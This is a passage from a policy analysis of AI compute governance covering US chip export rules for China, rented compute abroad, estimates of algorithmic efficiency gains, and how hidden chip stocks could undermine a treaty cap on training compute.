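The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027. At $40,000 per B300, that money would buy 1.1 to 1.6 million chips, or about 3 to 4 million H100e. Some of it would have gone to networking equipment, and some of the lost sales would have served customers outside China. Even so, the forecast suggests that rented computing was about to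 grow much faster than China's own production. Nvidia expects no loss of revenue because other customers are waiting for the chips.

### Customer checks and the legal basis for them

BIS expects exporters of advanced chips to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including who owns those customers. If a data centre refuses to provide this information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The check extends beyond the direct customer to companies that train or provide models for Chinese firms, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

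The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them to serve Chinese companies above the limit. But it applies to exporting chips or changing their use abroad, so it does not seem to cover US data centres that rent to Chinese customers. It also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose what to show users of online shops and social media. A company like ByteDance could try to pass off other work as recommender work.

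The rule's limit is low if the aim is to deny Chinese companies computing power, but high if the aim is to enforce a strict cap on it. A data centre can rent up to roughly 760 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence, enough to complete two training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. A customer who needed more could rent from several unlinked data centres.

The rule may also be open to challenge in court. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends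 in early January 2027. For now, BIS relies on its authority over the chips, which it says continues after export.

### Cutting off rented chips

For enforcement, the main difference between these routes is who controls the chips once they are running. Rented chips are in a country such as Malaysia or Japan, whose government can send inspectors or order the owner to end a customer's access. Chips that Nvidia sold to China or that smugglers took there are under Chinese jurisdiction, and nobody outside China can inspect them or switch them off without Beijing's help.

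Renting therefore gives other governments much of what supporters of chip sales want. Chinese companies keep depending on American hardware without owning it. The host country can also keep an inventory of the chips. In November Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

A cut-off can't undo work that is already finished. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters take up about 1.6 terabytes, which a customer could download in just over 20 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. The saved state of an unfinished training run is larger, but a developer could save it regularly and continue more slowly on chips in China. Host governments may also hesitate to cut off access, because their data centres depend on long contracts with Chinese customers.

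The November rule could increase or end the leverage that the United States gets from Chinese companies' use of rented computing. If Washington refuses most of the licences that existing data centres need by mid-February 2027, Chinese companies will lose much of their rented computing, and the United States will no longer be able to threaten to take it away. If Washington grants revocable licences, it will know who the customers are and can still cut them off later.

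## Measuring how fast the compute needed for a capability falls

Domestic production, smuggling and renting give Chinese developers more computing power, while better training methods let every developer get more capability from the computing power it already has. Better methods do little to change who is ahead, but they undermine a compute cap. Published estimates suggest that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 3 to 60 a year. Scher and colleagues would ban training new models above 10²⁴ FLOP. If a dangerous system takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, at those rates it would take only 10²⁴ after about one and a half to six years.

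Algorithmic efficiency is how much less compute a better method needs to reach the same measured performance. If a test score that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP last year takes 10²⁴ this year, efficiency has tripled. The name is a little misleading because much of the gain comes from better training data.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Catch-up is the fall in compute needed for a capability that some developer has already reached. Anyone with release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute can measure it. Frontier progress is the gain in the best models' capability from better methods, with compute held constant. Nobody can observe it directly, because that would require knowing what an old method would have achieved with far more compute than anyone ever gave it. Researchers instead train models of different sizes with one method, measure how performance rises with compute,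 and extrapolate.

The catch-up rate is probably faster than the frontier rate, because followers know that the capability is possible and can learn from the leader's methods and models. Negotiators should therefore plan for the catch-up rate if an agreement is meant to stop others from copying a dangerous system that already exists. If the agreement takes effect before anyone has built such a system, a violator has nothing to copy, so the frontier rate is the better guide.

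### Three estimates from 2024 and 2025

The figure of 3× a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper fitted a formula to over 200 test results of language models from 2012 to 2023, separating the effect of larger models and datasets from that of later methods. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), a 2.8-fold reduction each year. This estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it covers only pre-training and ends before reasoning models appeared.

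Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the rate at about 6×. Individual benchmarks (standard tests) become too easy within a year or two, so they first combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale for 179 models. They then assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training FLOP, k the benefit of more compute and b the quality of the methods. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation share a training method and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

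The weak point is k, which is estimated from twelve models. Llama 2 alone gives a rate of 4× and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their full range is 1× to 50×. They also assumed that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, which may be wrong.

The highest of the three estimates is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published the draft treaty with the 10²⁴ limit. The paper uses a simpler method. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it lists the models that reached the score with less training compute than any model before them. The slope of a line through these records is the rate of catch-up at that score. The median slope for models from 2023 to 2025 is 16×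 a year. An average that gives more weight to the better-documented scores is 57×, which MIRI rounds to 60×.

The lines range from about 2× a year at one score to 30,000× at another. MIRI therefore treats 20× as its overall estimate for catch-up, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models support a high figure. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to roughly 40× a year. But it cost more to use because it wrote much longer answers.

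### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement is noise. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from those two models gives a 240-million-fold efficiency gain per year, but Grok 4 had probably used more compute than it needed.

The studies also count different things. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and its data can produce all three rates. Methods shared across the field made training 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or 3–4× a year. The smallest model from a major developer able to reach a certain low score needed 50 times less compute by the end of the period, or about 6×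 a year. With small developers included, the reduction was almost 8,000-fold, or about 60× a year.

The slowest of these rates is for the average developer, and the fastest is for record holders. Records exaggerate progress, because a model can set one if its compute is underestimated or if it was trained for the test. But inspectors have good reason to watch records, since a violator would copy the best method available. A cap therefore has to allow for a faster rate than the field's average.

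On the other hand, statistical bias could make these estimates too high. Developers with the most training data also tend to have the best methods, which makes it hard to tell how much the extra data contributed. Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) argues that Ho and colleagues' 2024 method underestimates the contribution of data and so overestimates that of better methods. His first-pass correction makes the growth rate nine times lower, which would reduce 3× a year to 1.13×. At that rate, a fall from 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 50 years.

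That correction is probably too large, because individual comparisons show much faster progress. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as the 2020 model GPT-3, but it scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge. According to Epoch AI, this implies a gain of 2–5× a year.

Prices also suggest rapid progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the price of reaching a given score on a test of graduate-level science falls about 3.2× a year for open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports a guess of about 4× from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. These figures are close to the 2024 estimate, but they support it less than they appear to, because prices reflect the cost of using a model, which can fall without any change in the cost of training it.

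Anson Ho, first author on both the 2024 and 2025 papers, now guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". His guess is a sensible central value, mainly because it includes post-training, which the older figure of 3× a year leaves out.

### Gains that appear only in large training runs

All these rates could be misleading if better methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small language models with old and new components. Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. Their effects also overlapped, so all the changes together improved efficiency only eightfold, compared with the 22-fold improvement predicted by multiplying their separate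 gains.

The main exception was the switch from LSTMs, the leading design for language models before 2017, to the Transformer, which nearly all current ones use. The Transformer needed about eight times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable 2023 model, and got a 352-fold gain. Better balancing model size against the amount of training data, which also matters more in large runs, added a factor of 3.7. Smaller changes brought the total gain from 2012 to 2023 to 3,360-fold, or 2.1× a year.

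For very small models, Gundlach and colleagues could account for only a 76-fold gain over the same eleven years, or about 1.5× a year. Dwarkesh Patel and Han found almost the same rate, 1.57× a year, in a separate experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They combined the public training methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data alone gave a 12-fold efficiency gain over the period, compared with 3.7-fold for better models.

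If better algorithms help large training runs most, some of the apparent progress over time comes from growing compute. A cap on compute would then also slow the efficiency gains that weaken it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, capabilities would stop improving soon after compute stopped growing. Under a cap, developers might also miss some improvements, because a method that works well only in large runs looks unpromising in a small trial.

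This self-protection is probably incomplete. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from LSTM runs of less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to runs about 100,000 times as large, so a small error in the slope would change the result a lot. Epoch AI notes that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that more easily than gains from scale do. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would also use 77 times as much compute as training the 2023 models for which Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3,360-fold gain, so a violator just under the cap could use all the methods behind that gain.

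### From 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP

For the compute needed to fall 500-fold, the time required is

years = ln(500) ÷ ln(yearly rate)

The table also shows how many H100e a developer would need two years from now to train the same system in 90 days. Today, that takes about 163,000 H100e.

| Yearly rate | Basis | Years to 10²⁴ FLOP | H100e needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 5.7 | 18,000 |
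| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5 | 4,500 |
| 10× | Anson Ho's guess, 2026 | 2.7 | 1,600 |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 2.2 | 640 |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 1.5 | 45 |

Ho's 80% interval of 2× to 50× a year corresponds to 1.6 to 9 years. After two years at 3× a year, the violator still needs a data centre big enough for satellites to find, whereas at 60× a year the chips fit into a few server racks.

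Nobody has observed a 500-fold fall for a system close to this large. In MIRI's data, the trend lines for the more capable models each cover less than ten months, and the calculation extrapolates them over several years. The first model to reach a capability often uses more compute than necessary, which allows quick, one-time reductions in compute for later models. One critic of the MIRI post suspected that two such inefficient first models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were largely responsible for the result. MIRI removed both and still got a median of 16×, though the weighted average dropped from 57× to 44×.

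The critic's forecast was close to MIRI's. In late 2025, both predicted the least compute that a model as good as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would need a year later. MIRI expected a twentieth of the original compute, and the critic expected about a thirteenth. The critic added that benchmark scores would overstate the real gain, because developers increasingly train models to do well on these tests.

There may also be a minimum amount of compute that a given capability requires. A model trained with less compute usually has fewer parameters or has seen less text, so it cannot hold as much knowledge. We don't know where that minimum lies for a dangerous capability, so the estimates for the first year or two are more reliable than those for the fifth.

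### DeepSeek's training runs

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known case of a strong model trained with little compute. Training took just under two months and about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia slowed down for China. These figures are consistent, since they imply that the chips ran at about a third of their 16-bit peak speed.

DeepSeek put the cost of its official training run at about $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. It said in its technical report that this left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips. At $31,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost over $60 million. The $5.6 million is therefore a poor guide to the cost of developing such a model, but a better guide to the cost of copying one, because DeepSeek published its method and a follower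 could skip most of the experiments.

Over the next year, capability rose with little increase in estimated training compute. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, only 15% more than V3. It scored 65.9 on the index that MIRI used, while no model with a reliable compute estimate had reached 45 when V3 came out. Much of the difference probably comes from reasoning, and these estimates mostly leave out the compute used for it.

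Chinese developers have since used their efficiency gains to build better models rather than to reduce training compute. By the estimates given earlier, LongCat 2.0 took about three times as much compute as V3, and Kimi K3 about seven times as much. The compute used to train DeepSeek V4, partly on Huawei's Ascends, is less certain. Its larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, as many as LongCat. If it also used about as many parameters per token and as much training text as LongCat, it took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP.

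Leading developers elsewhere have increased their compute too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Wider access and a higher frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more developers reach a given capability. The performance effect lets each developer reach a higher capability with the compute it has. Both happen at once, so the developers with the most compute can stay ahead while others gain capabilities that used to be at the frontier.

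Suppose one developer has 500 times as much compute as another and both become three times as efficient each year. After 5.7 years the smaller one can build what the larger one built at the start, but the larger one still has 500 times as much compute and can now build something more capable. Efficiency gains therefore do little to weaken compute denial if its aim is to keep a rival behind. Mertens and colleagues support this for the most capable models, attributing 80–90% of their performance to compute. However, their data end in March 2025, before developers put much compute into reasoning.

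The leader can also keep its methods secret. Mertens and colleagues found that some companies get up to 61 times as much out of their training compute as small developers do. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that such secrets could make developers with little compute catch up more slowly, but would not stop them as long as the field still shared some progress.

Under a cap, the two effects no longer balance. Developers who obey it cannot use better methods to train larger systems, while a violator gets closer each year to what those methods would allow. Pilz, Heim and Brown expected large developers to discover dangerous capabilities first, giving governments some time to prepare defences before the capabilities spread. If a cap holds large developers back, the violator may discover such a capability first, before anyone else has prepared for it.

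### Copying a model instead of training one

A developer can save most of the compute by distilling a model that someone else has trained, which means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of the larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Estimates of training compute usually include only the student's share, so distillation appears in the statistics as a very large gain in efficiency.

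Distillation still requires someone to have trained the teacher model with the original compute, and the student rarely becomes much better than its teacher. If a cap took effect before anyone had trained a dangerous system, distillation could spread the abilities of existing models but could not create the dangerous system. The catch-up rates of 16× to 60×, which include distillation, would then probably be too high. If the dangerous system already existed, its owner could restrict access, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI's employees from Claude. That makes distillation harder, but a determined competitor can open accounts under other names.

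Open weights save even more compute, since anyone can download the finished model instead of training one. In 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap held for a dangerous capability, the public could have it long before the compute needed to train it fell to 10²⁴ FLOP, even if that requirement fell 60-fold a year. This depends on developers choosing to publish the weights, which governments could forbid, though they could not recall a model after its release.

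A downloaded model also needs little hardware. Barnett (2026) reports in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the leading open models take up around 1 terabyte. They would fit in the memory of 13 H100s. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside a monitored site, although it also limits memory. Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that governments should prevent the training of dangerous models, because controlling their use afterwards would be much harder. He adds that a state could not prove to others that it had deleted every copy.

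### Reasoning and agents raise the demand for compute

Some trends do not reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times, using compute on each attempt, and learns from the attempts that succeed. Reasoning models also write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and each equal gain in their scores typically requires multiplying the length of these chains.

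Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from ten times the pre-training compute. But these models cost much more to run, so part of the apparent saving in training is a shift of compute to later stages. Developers now also use extra compute in pre-training to make models cheaper to run. Patel and Han say frontier models train on up to 100 times as much data as would be best if only training compute mattered, so that a smaller model can do the same work.

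These trends favour large compute owners most when a task needs very many copies of a model. By MiniMax's own figures for its M4 model, one Ascend 950DT can serve about 16 users at once at 100 tokens per second each. At that speed, a thousand AI agents would need 63 chips, equivalent to about 31 H100s, and a million would need 63,000. A small hidden cluster is therefore enough to run a thousand agents, but a million would need a large data centre.

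The growing demand also creates a gap in caps that count only training compute. A violator could run a permitted model with far more compute, for example by having it reason longer or having more copies work together. If this made the model dangerous, inspectors would have to monitor use as well as training. Barnett notes that such use might still require clusters large enough to be monitored already.

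### Keeping a cap effective

The simplest response to rising efficiency is to lower the cap every year. If efficiency rises 3× a year, a cap that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² after three years to keep the same capabilities out of reach. The number of H100e needed to exceed the cap in 90 days would drop from 325 to 12. If efficiency rises 16× a year, that number would drop to about 20 after the first year and to one or two after the second. Inspectors would then have to look for single servers, and the ban would cover a growing number of harmless university and company projects.

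Governments would also have to agree on the rate. After two years, a cap based on 16× a year would be 28 times lower than one based on 3×. A schedule written into the treaty would avoid yearly negotiations, but if it assumed too slow a rate, dangerous training would become legal without anyone noticing. A low starting cap would delay this. If dangerous systems take 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is 500 times lower, and the table shows how many years it would take for that margin to disappear. In the meantime, however, the cap would forbid many safe models.

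A treaty could also restrict the research that makes training more efficient. Barnett thinks some restrictions would be necessary if governments wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. Inspectors could keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly, which is feasible while relatively few people can advance the frontier. But states might refuse to open classified programmes, and AI systems that could do the research themselves would make monitoring people much less useful.

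Much of this research also needs hardly any hardware. The largest of Patel and Han's training runs, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, would take one H100 about seven hours at 40% utilisation. No cap on compute could prevent experiments that small, so a restriction would have to cover what scientists may study and publish. It would be hard to write a rule that stops work on general efficiency but permits, say, a better model for medical images. Methods that help only in large runs would be easier to restrict, because the cap itself would prevent developers from testing them properly.

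Another option is to limit the number of chips instead of the size of training runs. Inspectors can count chips without knowing what they compute, and a limit on chips restricts reinforcement learning, long reasoning and large groups of agents as well as pre-training. Such a limit would slow progress but not stop it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that cheaper hardware, higher spending and better algorithms together raise effective compute (actual compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) about tenfold a year. If the number and performance of chips stopped growing, only the algorithmic gains would remain, which the paper estimates at threefold a year. Progress that now takes a year would then take a little over two.

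A limit on chips would be more disruptive than a limit on training, because the same chips run services that people use every day. It would also be harder to negotiate. A freeze at current levels would leave China with about a seventh of the American stock, and the Chinese government would have little reason to accept that. An equal limit for both countries would require the United States to shut down most of its chips or let China catch up.

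## Combining the channels into a timeline

China's share of the world's AI compute will probably shrink for the rest of the decade, while the number of chips needed to break a compute cap falls much faster. The table compares these trends, using inputs from the earlier sections "Estimating how many AI chips China can make", "Estimating how many chips have been smuggled", "Counting licensed sales and computing rented abroad" and "Measuring how fast the compute needed for a capability falls". The two cap rows are for a system that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train at the end of 2026.

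| Use | Quantity | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | China's compute as a share of America's | 10–19% (modelled) | 7–11% (modelled) | 2–5% (guessed) | 1–5% (guessed) |
| Denial | H100e a year China could make without foreign memory | Almost none (modelled) | 0.4–0.5 million (modelled) | 1–2.2 million (modelled) | 8–18 million (guessed) |
| Inventory | Smuggled H100e in China | 0.3–1.6 million (modelled) | 0.3–2.1 million (guessed) | 0.3–3 million (guessed) | 0.3–4 million (guessed) |
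| Cap | H100e needed to train the system in 90 days | 0.5–2.6 million (guessed) | 163,000 (modelled) | 640–18,000 (guessed) | 3–2,000 (guessed) |
| Cap | Share of 660,000 hidden H100e that inspectors must find to prevent this | 0–26% (guessed) | 75% (modelled) | 97–99.9% (guessed) | Over 99.7% (guessed) |

No cell is labelled "measured" because nobody has counted any of these things directly. The customs records that Epoch AI compiled come closest to a direct count. By those records, China's total for chips delivered up to June 2026 is about 14% of the American total, slightly above the range for the end of that year.

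The first row leaves out computing that China rents abroad. It assumes that the world adds 30 million H100e in 2026 and that 78% of new compute goes to the United States. After 2026, the low estimate of China's share assumes that world additions grow 2.5× a year, and the high estimate assumes 2.1×. The inventory row assumes either that smuggling stopped after 2025 or that it continues at 480,000 H100e a year. The cap rows use efficiency gains of 3× to 16× a year.

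In the first row, China's hardware lag grows from about two years in 2025 to between three and four in 2028. The last row, which matters more to an inspector, shows that finding three quarters of the hidden chips would be enough today, but even 97% might not be enough by 2028.

### Growth rates compared

Forecasts of China's catch-up depend heavily on which chips count in the starting year. Huawei's total output in 2026 is about 880,000 H100e, and reaching the optimistic 2030 forecast of 12–18 million would require growth of 1.9–2.1× a year, slower than the world's. But only about 120,000 of the 880,000 H100e use Chinese-made HBM, and growth from that base would be 3.2–3.5× a year.

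| What grows | Yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Huawei's output, from all 2026 chips | 1.9–2.1× |
| Huawei's output, from 2026 chips with Chinese HBM | 3.2–3.5× |
| Nvidia's output, 2026–2028 | 2.1× |
| New AI compute worldwide | 2.5× |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3× |
| Compute in the largest training runs | 5× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3–16× |

Neither base is quite right, because the larger one includes a stockpile of foreign memory that Huawei cannot replace and the smaller one leaves out chips whose slower memory China probably makes itself. Counting all chips with Chinese memory gives a base of about 500,000 H100e and growth of 2.2–2.4× a year. So even in the optimistic case, China would roughly keep pace with the world but not catch up.

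Chips with Chinese HBM currently provide about one H100e for every 250 that the world adds. Even at the higher rate, if their output kept growing 3.2–3.5× a year and the world's additions grew 2.5×, their output would take 16 to 24 years to match the world's additions. The optimistic forecast also puts most of the growth at the end, since it requires output to rise about 2.9× a year until 2028 and then 3.5–4.2× a year until 2030.

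China does better when chips are compared by memory bandwidth, which matters most for generating text. In Epoch AI's comparison, Huawei would ship 1.4% as much total bandwidth as Nvidia in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM. The arithmetic capacity it ships would rise only from about 0.5% to 1% of Nvidia's.

Growth in the world's AI computing power may slow. According to Epoch AI, new capacity grew about 6× in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. There are some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant.

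Efficiency belongs in a separate calculation because it multiplies what every chip can do. If *C* is China's compute, *U* is America's and *A* is the efficiency of methods that both can use, then

relative compute = (C × A) ÷ (U × A) = C ÷ U

*A* cancels out, so better methods leave China's relative position about where it was. Under a cap there is nothing to cancel it:

what a run at the cap can achieve = FLOP limit × A

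Efficiency gains help a small hidden cluster as much, proportionally, as they help a training run at the compute limit. If efficiency improves 10× a year, the cluster's effective computing power grows by as large a factor in one year as China's HBM-based production would in nearly two years at its fastest forecast rate.

### Denying China a frontier run

Suppose Washington wants to prevent Chinese developers from carrying out a frontier training run, without any agreement. Its ability to do so depends on whether "frontier" means a fixed standard or one that keeps rising.

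The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Repeating it in 90 days would take 163,000 H100e of Nvidia chips. It would take 290,000 to 540,000 H100e of Ascends at the utilisation and failure rates assumed for Horinger, which has about 81,000 H100e. The Ascends needed would be between a third and three fifths of everything Huawei will make in 2026, and they would all have to work as one system.

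Renting computing power is the easier route in 2026. The cluster that ByteDance planned to share with Oracle in Southeast Asia would provide about 625,000 H100e. On paper, it could finish a run of this size in just over three weeks. Whether Washington can deny Chinese companies such a run therefore depends first on how it applies the November rule to existing data centres, and then on Huawei's chips.

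If Washington did close that route, better methods would soon put the same capability within reach again. If methods improve 3× a year, matching today's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take only 100,000 to 180,000 H100e of Ascends by late 2027. Horinger should have 141,000 in early 2028. A complete cut-off might therefore delay a domestic run of this kind until about 2028, two and a half years after Grok 4. The delay in capability could be shorter, because Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3's pre-training took only about a twentieth of Grok 4's compute.

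A target that keeps rising is much harder for China to reach. Training compute cannot keep growing fivefold a year forever, because it would outpace the supply of chips, but Epoch AI finds that the largest data centre has also doubled in computing power every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 has 1.1 million H100e. If the largest site kept growing at that pace, it would have about 12 million by late 2028, more than the 5 to 9 million that the first table implies for all of China. Even at the world's slower growth rate of 2.5× a year, it would have 7 million.

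Denying China computing power can therefore keep it well behind the leaders through 2030, but can only delay its access to any particular capability. If a government fears what a rival could do with a certain system, this delay gives it perhaps two years. Denial is more useful to a government that mainly wants to stay ahead, provided it keeps building its own computing capacity.

### Hiding chips under a low cap

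Now suppose that both countries agree to ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and one of them leaves some chips off its declaration. It takes only 325 H100e to break the rule in 90 days, but a run that small would not yet produce a dangerous system if such a system takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The larger run takes 14.6 million chip-days at 40% utilisation:

days needed = 14.6 million ÷ (hidden H100e × efficiency gain since the agreement began)

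A violator willing to train in secret for a year needs about 40,000 H100e at the start of the agreement. Two years in, it needs 4,500 if efficiency rises 3× a year, or 400 if it rises 10×. The table shows how long the run would take with three sizes of hidden stock.

| Hidden H100e | At the start | After two years at 3× | After two years at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 years | 4.5 years | 5 months |
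| 10,000 | 4 years | 5 months | 2 weeks |
| 100,000 | 5 months | 2 weeks | 1–2 days |

The shortest times are not realistic, since many training steps must happen in sequence and the violator would also need time for experiments. But the general pattern is robust. A stock of chips that is nearly useless at first can become dangerous within a few years, even if the violator never gets another chip.

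### What can reveal a hidden data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats hidden clusters as a separate problem from the misuse of declared ones. A violator will look for the weakest part of a verification system, so excellent monitoring of declared sites doesn't make up for poor detection of undeclared ones. The paper describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the links between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies.

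All six are meant for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months. A 10²⁴ FLOP run with 325 chips is well below that scale, although the 40,000-chip run is well above it.

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so 40,000 would draw about 52 megawatts. Huawei chips with the same total computing power would draw about 84 megawatts, judging by Horinger. An AI data centre draws power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. An electricity company can see this pattern, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and paper mills also produce it. Inspectors can therefore use utility records to decide where to look.

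The number of places to look rises steeply as data centres get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity as a 0.1-megawatt data centre.

Images of cooling equipment reveal large data centres. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A data centre for 10,000 H100e needs only about 2,000 square metres, so cooling towers beside it would look odd. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes infrared images as especially promising because the chips give off so much heat. It also notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, routinely uses satellite images to check governments' declarations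 and plan its visits.

The one-year run initially needs 52 megawatts on H100s, well above the roughly 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably find an unconcealed site. The power needed would fall below 10 megawatts after about 18 months if efficiency rises 3× a year, or after nine months if it rises 10×. Satellite imagery is therefore most useful at the beginning of an agreement, which is also when most of the hidden chips have to be found.

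Besides chips, a data centre needs cooling equipment, transformers and network switches, and the suppliers of these keep records. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors compare these records with declared sites and audit the owners' finances. For new chips, they propose following random samples from the factory to final destruction. If that works, inspectors need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement begins. Chips sold before then are harder to track because someone has to reconstruct where they went.

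Large projects are hard to keep secret because many people work on them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many people who built and maintained the data centres. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 94%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. Real chances would differ because a government would choose its staff for loyalty. AI systems that can do the engineering would also reduce the number of people involved.

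Scher and colleagues are fairly optimistic about whistleblowers. They argue that governments would sign such a strict agreement only if many people feared AI, and some of those people would probably work on any secret project. They also propose letting international inspectors interview staff to spot-check what each government reports. Whistleblower and interview programmes could start soon, whereas Baker and colleagues think a determined state could defeat the technical layers until researchers make much more progress.

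None of these methods provides much information about a few hundred chips, so a low cap relies on records made before the chips disappeared and on slowing the research that makes small clusters more capable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on such research, including a group for finding covert projects.

### Break-out time after leaving the agreement

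Break-out time is how long a state needs to build a forbidden system after deciding to. If the state leaves the agreement openly, its declared chips matter far more than its hidden ones. China would have roughly 3 to 4 million H100e at the end of 2026. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would take 5% of that if the chips performed like Nvidia's, or 10–15% if they were all Ascends. Break-out would therefore take about three months from the day China regained control of the chips, plus any time needed to reconnect them.

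The United States could do the same with about ten times as many chips, so withdrawing openly would gain China little. Hidden chips would give it a head start. A stock of 10,000 H100e running secretly for the first year would have done a quarter of the work. After two years, it might have finished the work before anyone announced a withdrawal.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a related danger in a pause between two leading AI powers. Each side can keep its promise not to advance while its stock of chips keeps growing, which shortens the time a secret project would need to reach the frontier. In the model, a country six months behind takes 12 months to catch up, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

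A pause on training that does not limit chip production therefore becomes harder to police each year, even if every party complies. Parties could lengthen break-out time by limiting new chips or by having inspectors confirm that some existing chips stay switched off.

### Lasting, closing or self-defeating

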